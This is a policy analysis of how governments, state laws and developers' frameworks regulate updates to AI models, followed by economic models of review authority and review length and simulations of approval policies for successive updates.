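Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to use these powers on its own initiative, usually after a model's release.

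### The US executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

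The order's 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. Some news reports, including Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), describe the 30 days as coming before public release instead. Unlike with an ordinary review deadline, nobody has to reach a decision. The order sets no standard that a model must meet, and it rules out using the framework as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. A developer could therefore release a model even after being told it is dangerous.

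The order contains no rule for updates. It refers to models "under development" and to their release, but does not specify what happens if a developer retrains a model already on sale and makes it much better at finding security flaws. A developer might reasonably submit the new version as a covered model. But the benchmark measures only cyber capability, so it would not cover an update that weakened a safeguard against biological weapons.

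### How 90 days became 30

An early, unsigned draft of the executive order would have made the vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The draft that Trump planned to sign on 21 May made it voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days.

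Trump cancelled the signing hours beforehand. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes an overnight campaign against the draft by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser. Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" to America's lead over China. The order he signed twelve days later was nearly identical except for the 30 days.

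Sean Cooksey of BGR called the change a minor win for the industry and noted that companies still feared a voluntary scheme would later become mandatory. Neither Lennett nor BGR mentions an estimate of how long the tests take. The 30-day window looks like a political compromise. Evidence from regulators that already work to deadlines could help show whether such a short window harms the review.

### An unpublished framework and two testing institutes

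The Trump administration finished its AI framework by 1 August, an official confirmed without giving details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September.

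More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to release the framework's text. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that officials had shown it to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Without the text, small developers could hardly decide whether to take part, and outsiders could not tell whether the agencies had filled the order's gap on updates.

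Some testing predates the order. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 with the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department. Before the order came out, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to submit new models, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. When the government announced the 2024 agreements, it said the center would get access to major new models before and after public release, which at least allows the center to test later versions. The center has no power to stop a release.

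Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on a similar voluntary basis, and in September 2026 the two governments' testing conflicted. Saskia Koopman reported in City AM (*White House tells AI giants to hold models back from UK safety watchdog*, 2026) that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before the British institute saw them. A US official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying initial access was limited to US organisations, but the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

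A British official confirmed the American request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration soon dropped the request. By 11 October, American developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which carried a Reuters account of a Telegraph report.

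If the two institutes tested one after the other and each needed 30 days, a developer would wait 60 days for both, and under commercial pressure it might well drop the second test. The institutes could avoid this by testing at the same time. Sharing results would also help, because one institute may take weeks to rediscover a weakness that the other has already found.

### An export order that worked like a recall

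On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order ruling out mandatory preclearance, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to its Mythos or Fable models. The letter gave no reason, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

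Commerce eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 for certain partners on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that Lutnick said in the letter ending the restrictions that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Lutnick also wrote publicly that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) notes that neither side explained what technical changes Anthropic had made. For 18 days, the US had something close to prior approval for one company's released models, without a published test the models had to pass to go back on sale.

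The legal basis is doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown sets out the problems in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). Commerce relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence, but it had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had the power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

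At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, but it warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". Other developers have a strong reason to cooperate, even if the order is voluntary on paper, because they have watched a competitor lose its best product for 18 days.

### The White House accord and its dates

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks that each company should have: internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The controls cover models "during training and deployment", so they should apply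 to updates, but the accord doesn't specify how large a change requires a new audit.

It is also not binding. It has no penalties, no supervising agency and no detailed standard for what an auditor must test, as Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its own update procedure without checking whether the procedure was any good.

CNA (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies and officials agreed on dates for the first steps. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by the same date. These deadlines are for setting up the checks and don't limit how soon a company may release an update.

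### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model "or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. If the developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, the report must also summarize its assessment of catastrophic risks and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

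SB 53 requires each large developer to explain, in a published safety framework, how it decides when a model has been "substantially modified" and needs a new report. The law doesn't define the term, so two companies could make the same update and have different duties. Each developer must follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

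*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains that California trusts companies to design their own risk management and make the evidence public, and gives public bodies ways to verify the companies' claims. The report credits the state's law, SB 53, with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (SB 315).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It treats modified models much as California's law does, but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The legislature's original version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban. Under both laws, a developer may release an update even if its report is alarming, as long as it publishes the report on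 time.

### What the developers promise

Because state law can hold developers to their own frameworks, the wording of these documents matters more than it used to.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the most explicit rule on updates. The rule covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability level that existing safeguards do not address. Its examples include a significant new feature that makes the previous assessment out of date and an incremental update that is unexpectedly capable.

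The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment if a model was notably more capable, defined as equivalent to a fourfold increase in computation, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Version 3, in force since February 2026, instead relies on public risk reports every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publicly explain how the model changes the analysis. The old six-month trigger directly addressed a single model's gradual improvement through many small updates. A regular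 report can also cover these updates, but they may have been in use for months by the time it appears.

If a developer lets an existing model browse the web and run programs without changing its weights, OpenAI's rule on new features would probably apply. Under Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's frameworks, it depends on whether the company thinks the model has become meaningfully or significantly more capable. An update that makes a model more inclined to flatter its users and agree with their delusions might not trigger any of the three companies' rules, since they concentrate on capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. The EU's Code covers this case better because its trigger includes the model's tendencies, but the developer would still need to connect the change to a systemic risk.

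All three companies also take their rivals' actions into account. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with the same dangerous capability and weaker protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the reduction publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a dangerous model unilaterally if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Google DeepMind stated in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

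A sensible argument for these clauses is that one company's restraint may prevent little harm if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere. But each company judges the others from outside and has a commercial interest in concluding that they are less careful. OpenAI's conditions limit this problem more than the other two companies' do, because OpenAI has to disclose its decision and can't simply match the weakest rival.

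### The regimes compared

| Regime | Does it cover updates? | What triggers a review? | Who reviews, and when? | Can a government block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Yes, once the duties apply | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | Usually the developer, before release | Yes, authorities can order a system off the market |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Yes | Under the Code, a material change that undermines the safety case | Developer before release; AI Office receives the report within five business days | Yes, usually after release |
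| US executive order | No rule for updates | NSA's classified cyber benchmark | Federal agencies, for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | No |
| US export-control letter | Yes, in Anthropic's case | Commerce's own judgment | Commerce, with no time limit | Yes, but the legal basis is in dispute |
| White House accord | In principle | Not specified | Company team, external auditor and board committee | No |
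| California's SB 53 | Yes | A substantial modification, by the developer's own criteria | Developer, which reports by the time of release | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes | Close to California's | Developer, which reports by the time of release | No |
| Company frameworks | Yes | Mainly a significant gain in capability | The company, on its own timetable | No |

### Should the US government be able to block a release?

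Supporters of a federal power to block models can point to the clauses about rivals, in which each developer reserves the right to do less if the others do less. A rule that bound all developers would remove much of that pressure. In June, OpenAI itself called for independent audits and mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

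The export letter is another argument for a statute. Without one, the government still blocked a model, using a law meant for something else and no published standard. A statute could set out what counts as too dangerous, how quickly officials must decide and how a developer can appeal. Developers might prefer such rules to another export letter.

The main objection is that officials would block too much. Anthropic argued in June that the government had acted because of a narrow way around one model's safeguards, and that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. This objection is serious because Britain's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that it had found a general method of bypassing the safeguards in every system it tested. A law that banned any model with such a weakness would ban all of them, so the legal test would have to depend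 on how much harm the weakness makes possible.

Critics also fear abuse. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government could use its involvement in early access against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, and Anthropic was suing over the label. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours limited regulation, worries that open-ended powers over security could be extended to decisions about content. An independent agency and a right of appeal would reduce these risks, though an appeal that takes months would do little for a company whose product is off the market.

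Another objection is that mandatory review would favour large companies. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI's proposal may reflect business interests as well as safety concerns, because big developers can afford the process and cheaper Chinese models might lose access to the American market. A high capability threshold would exempt most small developers, but a capable open model could still reach it and need review.

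A government power to halt updates is easier to defend than a requirement to approve them in advance, which would also delay fixes. A better rule would require developers to notify the government of significant updates and let it order a rollback if it found a serious danger. Customers could then keep using the previous version while the developer and the government argued. This would not work for models whose weights the developer has published, since nobody can recall the copies.

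Only Congress can create a general power of this kind. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill. The changes that Lau and colleagues describe would expand incident reporting, require audits of AI systems that help build new models, and override only state laws that are less strict, but they don't include a power to block releases. Trump's new AI task force, set up on 4 October, has 120 days, until the start of February, to recommend how to oversee the technology, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Its head, Jay Clayton, has so far emphasized reporting incidents after they happen.

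## Models of who should decide and how long review should last

Economists have models that bear on who should approve an update and how long the review should last. Some compare a local decision-maker who knows the conditions with a remote one who doesn't. Others compare the losses from waiting with the danger of going too fast. Most models of the first kind describe managers inside companies, so they apply to AI updates only by analogy.

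### Local knowledge and local bias

Suppose a hospital receives an updated sepsis model, and someone must choose the score, from 0 to 1, at which it triggers an alert. The best setting for patients depends on the hospital's staff and case mix, and is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The hospital knows the best setting, but alerts make work for its staff, so it prefers a setting that is too high by an amount b, its bias. A regulator has no bias but doesn't know the hospital's conditions. The harm grows with the square of the distance between the chosen setting and the best one.

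If the hospital decides, it is always wrong by b, and the loss is b². A regulator with no information does best by choosing 0.5, and its expected loss is the variance of the local conditions, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. The hospital should therefore decide if b is below about 0.29, which is a generous limit because it is more than a quarter of the scale.

The hospital could instead report what it knows and let the regulator decide. But it would gain by exaggerating, and the regulator knows this. With a bias of 0.1, the hospital can credibly report only whether the best setting is above or below 0.3. The regulator then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.65 or 0.15. A hospital whose best setting is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so hospitals on either side of 0.3 have no reason to lie. The report cuts the expected loss from 0.083 to 0.031,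 but letting the hospital decide would cut it to 0.010.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) found that delegating a decision to a subordinate works better than having the subordinate report to a superior who decides, unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the superior's uncertainty. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) explains that a biased party distorts its reports far more than it would distort the decision.

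They also describe a compromise, restricted delegation, in which the superior limits the options and lets the informed party choose among them. In the hospital example, the regulator could forbid any setting above 1 − b. The expected losses would be:

| Hospital's bias | Hospital decides freely | Hospital decides, with a cap | Regulator decides after a report | Regulator decides without a report |
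|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.35 | 0.123 | 0.065 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

With a cap, the hospital should decide whenever the bias is below 0.5. A pre-authorised change plan is a form of restricted delegation, but in that case the regulator gives the discretion to the developer.

The regulator needs to know the direction of the bias, however, because the cap would never affect the hospital's choice if the hospital wanted too many alerts. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that when the conflict depends on something only the local party knows, reporting may do better than full delegation. People may also be more honest than the theory predicts, as they were in the pair's laboratory experiment. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, suggests that when two activities complement each other, giving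 the informed party control of one can make it report more about the other.

The calculation also changes if the remote authority is the developer. A biased developer would do worse than an impartial regulator, which strengthens the case for local control. But the developer may know a lot about the site from usage data. If that data removed three quarters of the developer's uncertainty and the developer had no bias, the hospital should decide only if its own bias was below about 0.14. For a chatbot on the developer's servers, the developer may know more than the hospital about how the system behaves.

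A remote authority may also want to keep control for its own sake. *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (Dessein and Holden, 2021) shows that superiors who enjoy making decisions may fail to delegate even when they know too little to decide well.

Economists disagree about the value of a veto, which is the power a regulator has under prior approval. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the superior worse off than delegating outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino 2007) presents a model in which this result does not hold. The theory therefore gives no general reason to prefer or reject prior approval.

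### The right to decide and the power to decide

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior who hasn't learned enough to form her own view approves whatever her subordinate proposes, because she might otherwise pick something worse. If a regulator understood only one update in five well enough to judge it, developers would in effect decide the other four, even if the regulator had the legal right to decide. Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to defer in this way more often when they have too many cases or too little time.

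Keeping formal authority also gives subordinates who expect to lose the argument less reason to study the problem, so delegation encourages local people to find out more. But Aghion and Tirole point out that closer supervision improves behaviour when both sides know in advance what misconduct looks like, as with embezzlement. Updates involve both situations, so a regulator could let the hospital choose the alert threshold, which takes initiative to get right, and still inspect the test records, because skipping a required test is plain misconduct.

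Deimen and Szalay (2016), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, add that delegation affects which information the expert gathers. In their model, an expert who must persuade someone else studies questions that matter to both of them, while an expert with the final say studies only what matters to himself. A hospital with full control might therefore measure the workload from alerts more carefully than missed cases.

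Aghion and Tirole also consider an arrangement in which the subordinate can act without approval but the superior can stop the project later. Stopping it is burdensome, so she intervenes only when the loss from letting it continue is large. This resembles notifying a regulator that can order a rollback. The developer keeps much of its initiative, and the regulator can save its attention for serious cases. The arrangement depends on reversal being less of a burden than the harm it would prevent, which may not be true once the developer has deleted the old version or published the new weights.

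### When sites affect one another

In the hospital example, a bad setting harms only one hospital's patients. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models two sites that also lose money when their decisions don't match. Each site's loss is the squared gap between its decision and its local ideal, plus δ times the squared gap between the two decisions. If δ is 1, a gap between the two decisions costs each site as much as an equal gap between its own decision and its local ideal. Two hospitals that share doctors might be harmed by a mismatch in this way, because an alert that means one thing at the first hospital could mean another at the second.

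Alonso and colleagues show that even a very strong need for coordination need not favour giving decisions to headquarters. As coordination becomes more important, headquarters pays less attention to local conditions. Managers respond by exaggerating them, and headquarters learns less. Managers who talk directly to each other become more honest, because each is more willing to adjust to what the other says.

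If each manager puts less than 17/28 (about 61%) of the weight on their own site and the rest on the other, local control works better than central control, however important coordination is. Local control also works better when coordination matters little, however selfish the managers are. Central control works better only when managers strongly favor their own sites and coordination matters a lot.

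The difference in expected loss between local and central control can be very small. With δ at 1, the variances of the two sites' conditions adding up to 1, and managers putting 60% of the weight on their own sites, the formulas give an expected loss of 0.420 under local control and 0.421 under central control. If managers care only about their own sites, the loss is 0.50 under local control and 0.46 under central control, and central control has the lower loss once δ passes about 0.2. Independent hospitals and competing robotaxi fleets are probably closer to this case than to the 61% threshold, so the result supports local control mainly within a single hospital group or company.

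A shared standard is a good reason for central control when sites have little stake in one another's results. For example, if vehicles from different fleets exchange warnings, each fleet may prefer the message format that suits its own software, so one authority should choose the format for all of them.

Central control also suits faults that appear at every site, because the developer or regulator can combine the evidence. Suppose a fault affects one patient in 1,000, and each of 95 hospitals treats 200 patients a month. One hospital would see a case about every five months and might dismiss it as bad luck. A developer with reports from all 95 would see about 19 cases a month. Local conditions would also matter less to the decision, since the same repair would work everywhere.

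But a single decision for every site can spread a new fault to all of them. Suppose 100 hospitals choose independently, and each has a 5% chance of choosing a harmful version. On average five will do so, and more than 15 is very unlikely. If one authority chooses for everybody, the average is still five, but there is a 5% chance that all 100 hospitals will use the harmful version at once, leaving patients nowhere else to go. A staged rollout reduces this danger without giving up central control. Local choice reduces it only if hospitals run their own tests, since hospitals that all trust the developer's test will miss the same faults.

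### How long a review should last

The following calculation is an illustration made for this report, with invented numbers. A developer has finished an update that has a probability p of containing a serious fault. If the developer releases the fault, it does harm H. Reviewers find faults at a rate λ, so the chance that an existing fault is still hidden after t days is e^(−λt). Each day of delay costs c, because users have to wait for the improvement. The expected loss is:

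pH·e^(−λt) + ct

Review should stop when another day would prevent only as much harm as it costs. The best length is therefore:

t = (1/λ)·ln(λpH/c)

Suppose an update has a 5% chance of containing a hidden fault (p), which would cause $100 million of harm (H). Review finds such faults at a rate of 0.1 a day (λ), and each day of delay costs $100,000 (c). At first, a day of review prevents about $500,000 of expected harm, five times what it costs. The benefit falls as the easier faults are found, and it equals the cost after about 16 days. By then, the chance that the update contains a hidden fault is about 1%. The expected loss, including the cost of the delay, is $2.6 million, compared with $5 million for an immediate release.

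If λpH is smaller than c, the best length of review is zero. This can happen because the update is harmless or because the tests are poor. If reviewers found faults at a rate of only 0.02 a day, even the first day of review would not be worthwhile, and more time would not help until the developer had better tests.

The best review length rises slowly with the size of the harm. With the other numbers unchanged, 30 days would be best for a harm of about $400 million, and 90 days for about $160 billion. But if reviewers found faults at a rate of 0.03 a day, 90 days would be best for a harm of about $1 billion. The choice between 30 and 90 days therefore depends partly on how quickly reviewers find faults, which the agencies could measure by planting known faults in a model and timing the reviewers.

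Aghion and Tirole reach a related result for a superior who can study a subordinate's proposal until the product becomes obsolete. The sooner the product will become obsolete, the less time she spends on study, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves the proposal without studying it. Reviewers of an AI model that a successor will replace in a few months would face the same kind of time limit even without a legal deadline.

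A fixed review period wastes time on updates that soon prove safe and may end too early for doubtful ones. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) proposes that a regulator approve a product once the evidence is strong enough and otherwise ask for more. The regulator would pay part of the cost of the trial, and the developer could give up at any point. This seems better than releasing updates automatically after a set date, though developers would find it harder to plan a launch.

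### How commercial pressure shortens review

Developers seldom pay for all the harm their products do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harm is delayed, widely spread or difficult to trace. In the illustration, a firm that bears a quarter of the harm would stop reviewing after about 2 days instead of 16 and release the update with about a 4% chance of a hidden fault. A firm that bears a fifth or less would not review the update at all.

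Competition also pushes firms to shorten review. Suppose a rival is about to launch, and each day of delay costs the firm another $200,000 in lost customers. The rival gains this money, so society doesn't lose it, and the best length of review for society is still 16 days. But a firm that paid for all the harm would stop after 5 days, and one that paid for a quarter of it would not review at all. Making the second firm pay for all the harm would add 5 days of review, and removing the rival would add only 2. Doing both would add 16, because each change has more effect once the other is in place.

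*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the same two pressures in a model of how fast companies develop AI. In the model, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research. Gan attributes 65% of the extra risk of catastrophe to the contest for commercial leadership if the risk at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that risk is 25%. Both shares are averages over the two possible orders of removing the pressures.

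The shares are much less certain than they look, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that companies in the model would race at the assumed speed, so the contest's share is whatever the other forces can't explain. Gan's more useful conclusion, about audits, is that the White House accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from going faster. Requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety work would still cut the risk from 75% to about 54%. The common rule on speed would cut it to about 4%.

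Rival firms may hold back without a rule if they fear a shared disaster enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that both lose all future profits if a disaster happens. When the risk is low, both race. At intermediate levels they may race or hold back, and when the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress, because it can build a lead before its rival reacts. However, most faulty updates don't threaten the whole industry. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice mainly harms its own developer and users, so fear of a shared disaster will do little to lengthen its review.

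Competition can also encourage safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on another firm's AI, and finds that they invest more in safety when they compete than when they coordinate. But competition also lowers their profits, which leaves them less to invest. The incentive is likely to be strongest where customers can recognise a safer product, as a hospital can by running its own silent test. Most people choosing a chatbot have no such way to tell. Companies may also behave differently when they are losing, since falling behind led to unsafe choices in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

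### When the update is a repair

If the update repairs a hazard that does $300,000 of harm a day, on top of the $100,000 a day that users lose by waiting, the best review lasts about 2 days. If the hazard does $400,000 of harm a day or more, the developer should release the repair immediately.

The careless firm in the earlier example also stopped its review after about 2 days, so an inspector can't tell from a review's length alone whether it was adequate. The inspector would also need to know what the update was for and how much harm the old version was doing. If repairs get a faster review, developers have a reason to describe ordinary updates as repairs, so a regulator should ask for evidence of the hazard.

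A regulator can make the opposite mistake, because the public may blame it for approving a faulty update but not for the accidents that happen during a delay. If it ignored the existing hazard and reviewed the repair for the usual 16 days, the expected loss would be about $7.4 million, compared with $5 million if the repair were released without any review.

Reviewers can take longer if the hazard is reduced while they work. If the hospital could cut the harm from $300,000 to $50,000 a day by returning to an earlier version or switching off the faulty feature, the best review would last about 12 days. A good rollback procedure is therefore useful even before anyone knows whether the new version is safe.

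Partial liability distorts the review of a repair less than the review of a new feature. If the only harm from delaying the repair is that the hazard continues, a firm that bears a quarter of that harm also bears a quarter of the harm from a bad repair. Because its share of both harms is the same, the firm reviews the repair for the right length of time. It would still have too little reason to develop the repair.

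### Harm that nobody can measure

All these review lengths depend on estimates of p, H and λ. For a narrow medical model, a hospital can estimate them from past errors and silent tests. For a general-purpose model that might help somebody attack a power grid, estimates of H could easily differ by a factor of 1,000. That difference would change the best review length by 69 days if reviewers found faults at a rate of 0.1 a day, and by 230 days at a rate of 0.03. The calculation also treats harm as a sum of money, but people may reasonably refuse to trade deaths against launch delays at a fixed price.

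More detailed models have the same difficulty. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) calculates how long a developer should restrict a new AI model to people who defend computer systems before attackers can use it too. Changing one input from 1 to 2 doubles the best period from 12 to 24 rounds of the paper's mathematical model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) examines a similar period before a developer publishes an AI model's weights. For some inputs, the best period is either a few days or close to two years, the longest the paper's mathematical model allows, and both are barely better than immediate release with safeguards.

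## Statistical studies of approving one update after another

Most approval rules treat each update as if it were the only one. Statisticians have studied what happens when a developer releases dozens of updates and applies the same test to each. A test that is sound for a single update can fail badly for a series.

Even a tight margin doesn't prevent bio-creep. Suppose a model is 90% accurate, and each new version may be up to one percentage point less accurate than the last. Ten updates that each lose one point would all pass, and accuracy would fall to 80%. A test that allows for chance is a little stricter, but with enough data, updates that each lose 0.8 points would still pass, and ten of them would lower accuracy to 82%.

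Luck can also let bad updates through. Suppose a developer proposes 20 worthless updates and tests each on new data, with a 5% chance of approving it by mistake. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of approving at least one is about 64%. The developer could bring the total risk back to about 5% by cutting the chance of a mistaken approval to 0.25% per test. But a good update that had an 80% chance of passing the original test would have only about a 37% chance of passing the stricter one.

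### Which version an update has to match

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) used simulations to compare six approval policies. A hypothetical developer had a model that classified patients as ill or healthy. They measured its sensitivity, the share of ill people it correctly identified, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly cleared. An update was acceptable if it reduced neither measure by more than 0.05 and improved at least one.

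Two of the policies needed no tests, since one approved everything and the other approved nothing after the original model. Another two used an ordinary test with a 5% error rate, one comparing each update with the last approved version and the other comparing it with the original.

The remaining two policies limited errors across the whole series of updates. Both required an update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version, and counted any other approval as bad. The "count" policy kept the expected number of bad approvals to at most 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds, with one proposal per round. Each proposal used up part of this allowance, which became available again once the proposal left the window. The "ratio" policy gave the developer a larger allowance for proven improvements. A version that clearly beat the previous benchmark became the new benchmark. The expected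 number of bad approvals could be up to 0.2, plus another 0.2 for each expected new benchmark, so four expected new benchmarks would allow one expected bad approval.

Feng, Emerson and Simon ran each simulation 50 times. In one, the proposals got steadily worse over 200 rounds. Each proposal lowered one measure by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, and the measure that fell alternated from one proposal to the next. Every proposal looked like a reasonable trade, but each consecutive pair left both measures 0.0125 lower. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. In a third, the developer retrained the model on a growing set of patients for 40 rounds. The table gives the sensitivity under each policy, and the results for specificity were similar.

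| Policy | Compares an update with | Worsening proposals, at the end | Rising and falling proposals, at the end | Retraining on more data, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | Nothing | No better than guessing | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Test against last version | Last approved version | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Test against original | Original version | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Count | Every approved version | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
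| Ratio | Every approved version | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Never update | Updates not allowed | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Each of the two ordinary tests failed in one of the first two simulations. When the proposals steadily worsened, testing against the last version let sensitivity fall from 0.79 to 0.72, while testing against the original almost stopped the decline. But when the model first improved and then declined, the original became too easy to beat, so the model could lose most of the improvement and still pass. Testing against the original then led to an average of six bad approvals in the worst 15-round window. A fixed benchmark, such as the one in the FDA's example of a change plan, therefore protects only the original level of performance.

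According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's medical regulator, the NMPA, requires developers to submit a model retrained on new data for review if its performance differs significantly from that of the last registered version. Because this benchmark changes only when a new version is registered, the rule limits gradual decline between registrations. However, "no significant difference" is a weak standard if the test is small. If a developer tested each version on a separate set of 200 cases, a measured fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% would not be statistically significant. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem because the developer must show that any loss is small, which is harder to do with fewer cases.

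### What the protection costs

The stricter policies mainly delayed good updates. In the retraining simulation, every policy that allowed updates reached a sensitivity of about 0.95 by the end. But over the whole run, sensitivity averaged 0.92 when every update was approved and 0.83 under the count policy, so the count policy missed about ten more of every 100 ill patients. Most of this loss came from requiring updates to pass any test, since sensitivity averaged 0.84 even with the ordinary test against the last version. Controlling errors over the whole series lowered the average by only one or two more percentage points.

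Approving every update was also risky, even when the developer was only retraining the model on more data. It led to an average of nearly four bad approvals in the worst window.

The extra protection lowered performance relatively more when each proposal was a large improvement. In a simulation where every proposal was four percentage points better than the version in use, average sensitivity was 0.79 with no testing, 0.77 with the ordinary test against the last version, and about 0.75 with the count policy.

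Feng, Emerson and Simon note that companies have changed medical products to extend patents, or to make it harder for competitors to compare their own products with one that keeps changing. The count policy would modestly deter such pointless updates, because they would leave a developer less allowance for useful ones.

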